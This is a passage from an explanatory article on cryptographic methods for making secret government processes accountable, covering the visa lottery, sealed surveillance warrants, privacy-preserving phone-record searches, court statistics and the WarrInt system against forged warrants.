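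The redesign also doesn't stop the department from inventing applicants. If the department adds 10,000 fictitious entries to 90,000 real ones, a fair draw gives about a tenth of the winning places to people who don't exist, and officials can give those places to anyone they like. Real applicants can check that the department included them, but not that everybody else is real. Publishing the names would help, but applicants don't want others to know that they entered. Kroll and colleagues point to research on secure voting for possible methods. Karamuk and colleagues face a similar limit, since a fair sample of the committed items doesn't show that the company committed to all its items.

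There is no public sign that the State Department adopted the redesign. The department's final rule of March 2026, *Visas*, requires entrants to supply passport details and a scan. This makes it harder for applicants to cheat but gives outsiders no way to check the department. A checkable result would still be useful, even for catching simple mistakes. In its *Update on Diversity Visa (DV) Program 2026*, the department told a small number of British entrants to look up their results again because it might have reported them wrongly.

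By November 2026 it was uncertain whether there would be another diversity visa draw. The State Department had paused issuing the visas in December 2025. Its *Diversity Visa Issuance Updated Guidance* (2026) reported that, after a court order, that pause was no longer in effect as of 28 August 2026, but also announced a pause on all diversity visas with immediate effect. It was therefore unclear whether officials had started issuing them again. Registration for the 2027 lottery had not opened. A federal judge ordered the department to open it by 1 November, but an appeals court suspended the order on 29 October. A Russian lawyer in Los Angeles who wanted to enter the lottery then brought a new suit, according to Rahman's *Green card update* (2026). In October the House sent its judiciary committee a bill to abolish the programme, according to EconoTimes' *Court Sets DV-2027 Registration Dates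 as Lawmaker Seeks Lottery Repeal* (2026).

### Rules that stay hidden for good

The visa lottery's rule and the airport's 5% are both public. Economists have studied cases in which the rule, including any probabilities in it, should stay secret. They call a rule a mechanism if it turns what participants report, such as their bids, into an outcome. A seller normally announces the mechanism so that buyers can see she is bound by it, but the announcement can reveal her costs.

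Goethe once tried to keep such a secret by leaving a sealed minimum price for one of his works with his lawyer. The publisher was to make an offer without knowing the price. The lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell the story and show how to do without the lawyer. Their protocol has three messages:

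1. The seller sends a commitment to the mechanism, with a proof that it has certain properties. She might prove, for example, that buyers do best by reporting honestly what the item is worth to them, and that nobody loses by taking part.
2. The buyer reports her value.
3. The seller announces the outcome, with a proof that it follows from the committed mechanism.

Canetti and colleagues define the two guarantees precisely. "Hiding" means that if two mechanisms with the proved properties give the same outcome for the same reports, a buyer with realistic computing power has at most a ½ + ε chance of guessing which one the seller used, where ε is a tiny number that the designer chooses. "Committing" means that if the seller departs from the mechanism, the buyer's check fails with probability at least 1 − ε. Both guarantees rely on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard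 to solve.

When a mechanism uses chance, the announced outcome must be drawn at random according to the committed probabilities, which the buyer never sees. An airport could in principle use the same approach to keep its search rate secret and still prove that the rate was below 10%. Kroll's design keeps the rule secret until a court orders the decision-maker to reveal it, whereas here the seller never has to reveal it to anyone. Buyers can still learn from the outcomes. If a buyer offers 80 for an item with a hidden minimum price and the seller proves that the offer was too low, the buyer knows that the minimum is above 80.

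## Warrants carried out under seal

The traveller in Felten's airport scheme knows that officers searched her, so she can check whether the search was proper, but a phone customer usually doesn't know when an agency reads her call records. Investigators have a good reason for secrecy, since a suspect who learns of the search can destroy evidence, but it also keeps the person with the strongest motive to complain from knowing about the search.

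In 2014 the press reported that the White House wanted to redesign the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records. Phone companies would keep the records, and the agency would need a warrant from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. A week later Kroll and Felten, with the cryptographer Dan Boneh and other colleagues at Stanford, released a draft paper on how to carry out such warrants. Felten described it in Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*.

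The draft has three main parties. A data source, such as a phone company, holds the records. An investigator, such as the NSA, wants to read one. A court authorises the access. The protocol gives three guarantees:

- When the court issues an order, it publishes a sealed version, which it can open later to reveal which record the order covered.
- Until then, only the court and the investigator can see which record that is.
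- The investigator can't read a record unless a valid order covers it and the court has published the sealed version.

The phone company doesn't necessarily learn at the time which record the investigator read. This stops an employee from warning the suspect, but it also removes a safeguard. A company can ordinarily contest an order it thinks is too broad, but it can't do so if it doesn't know whose record the order covers.

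### From encrypted record to unsealed order

Ukani, Greer and colleagues write in *WarrInt*, a 2026 paper on forged warrants, that the draft relies on identity-based encryption. In ordinary public-key encryption, the recipient creates a pair of keys, and the sender has to find the public one. In identity-based encryption, any text, such as an email address, can serve as the public key, and an authority with a master key computes the matching private key. A phone company can therefore encrypt a record to the label "555-0142, March", and whoever later obtains the private key for that label can read that record and no other.

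The draft contains several versions of the protocol, with different security properties. The scheme below is an illustration, not one of those versions. It uses the first practical form of identity-based encryption, which Boneh and Matthew Franklin devised.

The calculations use a mathematical group with a public element g, where raising g to a power is easy but recovering the power from the result is infeasible. The phone company picks a secret master key s and publishes P = g^s. A public hash function H turns each label L into an element H(L), and the private key for L is H(L)^s. An operation called a pairing lets anyone who knows P encrypt data under L so that only this private key can decrypt it.

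1. The company encrypts every customer's monthly record to its label and gives the investigator the whole encrypted collection. The investigator can see the labels but not the calls.
2. The investigator asks the court for record L. If the court agrees, it picks a random number b and publishes c = H(L) × g^b, with its signature and a zero-knowledge proof that it can open c. It gives b to the investigator. The public learns that an order exists and when the court issued it.
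3. The company checks the signature and the proof, and privately sends the investigator c^s. It can't tell which label is inside c. The investigator divides c^s by P^b. Since c^s = H(L)^s × g^(bs) and P^b = g^(bs), the result is H(L)^s, which decrypts the record.
4. When the seal ends, the court publishes L and b. Anyone can recompute c and confirm which record the order covered.

Tiny numbers can illustrate the third step, though they offer no security. In arithmetic modulo 23, g = 2 and s = 4 give P = 2^4 = 16. If H(L) = 3 and b = 5, the court publishes 3 × 2^5 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 4. The company returns 4^4 = 256, which leaves 3. The investigator divides this 3 by 16^5, which leaves 6. The result is 12, because 6 × 12 = 72 leaves 3. Computing the private key directly gives 3^4 = 81, which also leaves 12.

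The scheme prevents several kinds of cheating. An investigator without an order can't compute any private key, and one with an order for March can't use it to read April's data. The court can't skip publication, because the company answers only published orders. The court also can't claim later that the order concerned somebody else, because c is a commitment to L. But an unjustified order will be discovered only if somebody has it unsealed.

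The phone scheme's secrecy depends on its master key. In encrypted email, this is a known weakness of identity-based encryption, since the authority holding the key can read everyone's messages or leak their private keys. *Towards Black-Box Accountable Authority IBE with Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys* (2008) develops a remedy in which each identity has a huge number of possible private keys, so an authority that leaks one risks being caught and sued. In the phone scheme, the master key gives the company no new power, because it already has the records. But a thief who stole both the key and the investigator's encrypted collection could read every customer's call records.

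Felten reported that one of the more advanced versions in the draft was reasonably fast even on national-scale data. His announcement gives no running times, but the team released the code it used to measure them.

### If the court is dishonest or forgetful

If the court approves an order for a journalist's phone records on flimsy evidence, the investigator gets the records just as he would with a sound order. Felten accepted this, but pointed out that the court has to commit to the unjustified order, so a later challenge will uncover it. Someone still has to bring that challenge, and the journalist doesn't know about the order.

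If the court and the investigator collude, they can read as many records as they like, but the scheme above requires them to publish one entry for each record. Ten thousand improper searches would leave ten thousand entries, and a public that expected a few hundred would ask questions. Collusion is a realistic worry in one of Felten's examples, where an FBI agent is the investigator and a senior FBI official acts as the "court" by issuing a National Security Letter, a demand for records that needs no judge.

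If the company colludes, it can hand over the unencrypted records without any entry appearing in the log. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) found the same gap in their own system for sealed court orders. They rely on the trial judge to check that the log contains the right entries before prosecutors use the data as evidence. Much of the data that intelligence agencies collect never reaches a trial, so this check would not cover it.

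When a sealed order stays hidden indefinitely, the cause is often neglect. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose criticisms prompted the work by Frankle and colleagues, observed that courts forget many of their sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. In the 2018 system, the judge has to publish the seal's expiry date beside the commitment, and anyone can ask for the order on that date. If the court refuses, the refusal also becomes public, according to an account from MIT's CSAIL laboratory.

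Frankle and colleagues describe an audit log in Kroll's draft in which a "secret escrow key" encrypts much of the data. In general, an escrow key lets its holder read entries even if the court has lost the opening or won't release it, but the holder is also another party who could leak every order.

### Whistleblowers and defence lawyers

Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, commented under Felten's announcement that such systems could help make agencies obey the courts but would not protect journalism or democracy from mass surveillance. He argued that once a state treats a journalist's source as a criminal, it has grounds for a warrant, and it doesn't matter who stores the database. He concluded that people need ways to communicate anonymously.

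No warrant protocol can resolve this objection, because the warrant against the whistleblower may be valid. Cryptography can instead prevent the revealing record from being created, but then investigators can't use it against violent criminals either, so whether the record should exist is a political choice.

Another reader asked how defence lawyers would get to see the warrant and the affidavit, the sworn statement that persuaded the judge to issue it. If the court makes a cryptographic commitment to the affidavit as well as the order, the defence can later verify that it has received the original and not a version changed after the arrest. A judge still has to decide when the defence may see the affidavit and whether the evidence in it was good enough.

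A third comment was "Side channel attacks?" A side channel is a by-product, such as timing, that reveals a secret. The log itself can be a side channel. Frankle and colleagues note that in an area with little crime, a criminal organisation might change its behaviour if it learned only that a local judge had approved some surveillance. They suggest that judges sign entries anonymously as members of a larger group of courts, which hides the location but also gives the public less information.

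### Suspects without names

Kroll's protocol assumes that the investigator knows whose record to request. When the FBI investigated the High Country Bandits, it didn't know this, so it obtained lists of phones that had been near three banks when they were robbed. The lists covered about 150,000 users, and one phone matched all the times and places. Its owner was one of the robbers. The FBI had also collected the numbers of everyone else on the lists, and there was no procedure for checking what it did with them.

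*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) shows how several agencies can find the phone numbers common to a set of lists without seeing the other numbers. The agencies receive the lists encrypted under all their keys, with fresh randomness in each entry, so two encryptions of the same number look different. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a new layer without randomness, using a temporary key. Layers of both kinds can be removed in any order, so an agency can do this while the other agencies' layers keep the numbers hidden. When all have finished, identical numbers have identical encryptions, so the agencies can compare the lists and decrypt only the entries that appear in every one.

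Before decrypting, the agencies can see how many matches there are. If a search meant to be narrow has produced 500 matches, any agency can stop the process by deleting its temporary key. In a test with 150,000 entries, the protocol took 10.5 minutes, compared with 116.2 minutes for an earlier implementation by Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum.

A second protocol looks for a known suspect's associates. If everyone has 30 contacts, about 27,000 people (30 × 30 × 30) are within three calls of a suspect, and nearly all of them will be innocent. A warrant therefore specifies a phone number, a maximum distance and a maximum number of contacts. The limit on contacts prevents a suspect's call to a pizzeria from drawing in all its other customers. The phone companies return the associates' numbers in encrypted form, and the agencies can compare them with another list, such as phones near a crime. Using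 data from a Slovak social network, Segal and colleagues collected 27,338 encrypted entries in under two minutes.

These protocols require more trust than Kroll's in one respect. They protect bystanders only if every party follows the protocol, at least one agency does not collude with the others, and no phone company helps an agency cheat. Segal and colleagues suggest dividing the keys among three branches of government.

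Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, respond to colleagues who considered the project naive or harmful. One objection is that a compliant court could set the limits so high that agencies could decrypt everything. Feigenbaum and Ford call this view reasonable, but reply that it describes current practice, which citizens could change. They also discuss a subtler danger, which the researcher Paul Syverson named "function drag". Phone and internet networks may someday be able to work without producing revealing records, but agencies will find it easier to argue for keeping the records if they can already search them in a way that protects privacy. This is close to Stallman's worry, and Feigenbaum and Ford don't refute it. They still judge the research worthwhile, because governments will keep seeking the data and now often collect it unencrypted.

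### Statistics from sealed orders

Even if every order is lawful, the public may want to know how many there are. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts, but those figures come from the company's voluntary report. The courts' information is scattered among hundreds of judges, who can't simply pool their sealed files.

Frankle and colleagues' protocol lets judges compute totals without revealing their individual figures. A judge who has issued seven orders splits that figure into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to seven modulo a large number. She sends one to each of the 12 federal appeals circuits. Each circuit adds up the numbers it has received from all the judges, and the 12 sums together give the national total. Even 11 circuits working together couldn't discover how many orders she had issued.

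In a simulation on one computer, the circuits' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, slightly more than the number of federal judges. When the judges computed a total directly among themselves, the calculation took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges, all of whom had to stay online. Answering questions such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google data was much slower, taking tens of minutes for the larger groups.

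The system also checks individual requests. The judge commits to the email address in an order, the agency commits to the address in its request to the company, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the two addresses match. To avoid revealing which judge approved the request, the agency can instead prove that its address matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders. Each proof is 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking a match against 1,000 orders took about a third of a second.

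### Secret law and encrypted messages

Sometimes the legal rule is secret as well as the order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can interpret the law in opinions the public doesn't see. Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park, who both later worked on the 2018 system, addressed this case in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017). In their protocol, an agency commits to its records and proves in zero knowledge that they comply with a rule that is also hidden. Nobody can back-date a record, and the agency has to account for any it deletes.

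As with the bank's secret lending rule, such a proof doesn't show that the rule is acceptable. Segal and colleagues argue that public law must set out any procedure involving the private data of people not under suspicion, and that only the details of an investigation may stay secret. Goldwasser and Park's method is better suited to a rule that a legislature or court has at least reviewed in private.

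All these designs assume that a company holds readable records. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient have the keys, so a warrant served on the company yields no message text. One possible response is to give investigators a way to read messages and make its use accountable. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (2015) describes a system in which an authority chooses at regular intervals whose messages it will be able to open. The authority can later prove to any user it did not choose that it could not have opened her messages.

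Cryptographers distinguish prospective access, which covers only messages sent after a warrant takes effect, from retrospective access, which also covers earlier ones. Retrospective access is harder to build safely because a means of opening every message, including innocent people's, must exist from the moment someone sends it, in case a warrant arrives later. Segal and colleagues exclude this problem by proposing protocols only for records that companies already hold, and they expressly do not support back doors in personal devices.

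### How warrants reach companies now

No court is publicly known to have used any of these protocols. Ukani and colleagues, who interviewed judges, clerks, federal agents and company staff, call both Kroll's design and the 2018 system "blue sky".

The procedure they found in the American federal courts is much simpler. An agent swears an affidavit, and a magistrate judge signs the warrant in ink or pastes an image of a signature into a PDF. A clerk then adds a case number and perhaps a stamp, so the document changes after the judge signs it. The agent sends it to the company by email, fax, post or a web portal. Someone on the company's legal staff spends a few minutes checking that it looks right. Staff can't ring the court to confirm it, because most warrants are under seal and clerks may not discuss them.

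Forgers have exploited this. In September 2023 Verizon accepted a fake search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker. Criminals have offered to impersonate police for $100 to $250. A Brooklyn prosecutor forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Kroll's protocol would stop such forgeries because the company would release nothing without the court's digital signature. But the courts would need to replace much of their paperwork first.

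WarrInt works with the existing paperwork. After the judge signs, software reads the words on each page, signs them digitally and prints them as a page of barcodes at the end of the document. The company's software reads the barcodes, compares their contents with the text and highlights any differences. In tests, Ukani and colleagues altered email addresses and other identifiers. The system missed 3 of 640 alterations, but in each affected document it caught another alteration of the same identifier. Scanned pages produced an average of about two false alarms each, which an analyst has to dismiss by eye.

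WarrInt protects companies against forgers, but it doesn't stop a judge from signing bad orders or give the public any information. Until all 94 federal districts use it, a forger can pretend to be from one that doesn't. It also requires the courts to issue digital certificates to judges, which they don't yet do. A bill by three senators would have required digital signatures on court orders. The European Union has gone further, with rules that let a judge digitally sign an order for data in another member state. The rules were due to take effect on 18 August 2026, but by that February only five of the 27 member states had met their legal obligations.

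American courts have usually changed such procedures slowly. The federal rule on search warrants dates from 1946, but it didn't let agents swear affidavits by telephone until more than thirty years later, and it didn't allow electronic service for another 34 years after that. But worries about hacking have recently led many districts to require clerks to file sealed documents on paper.
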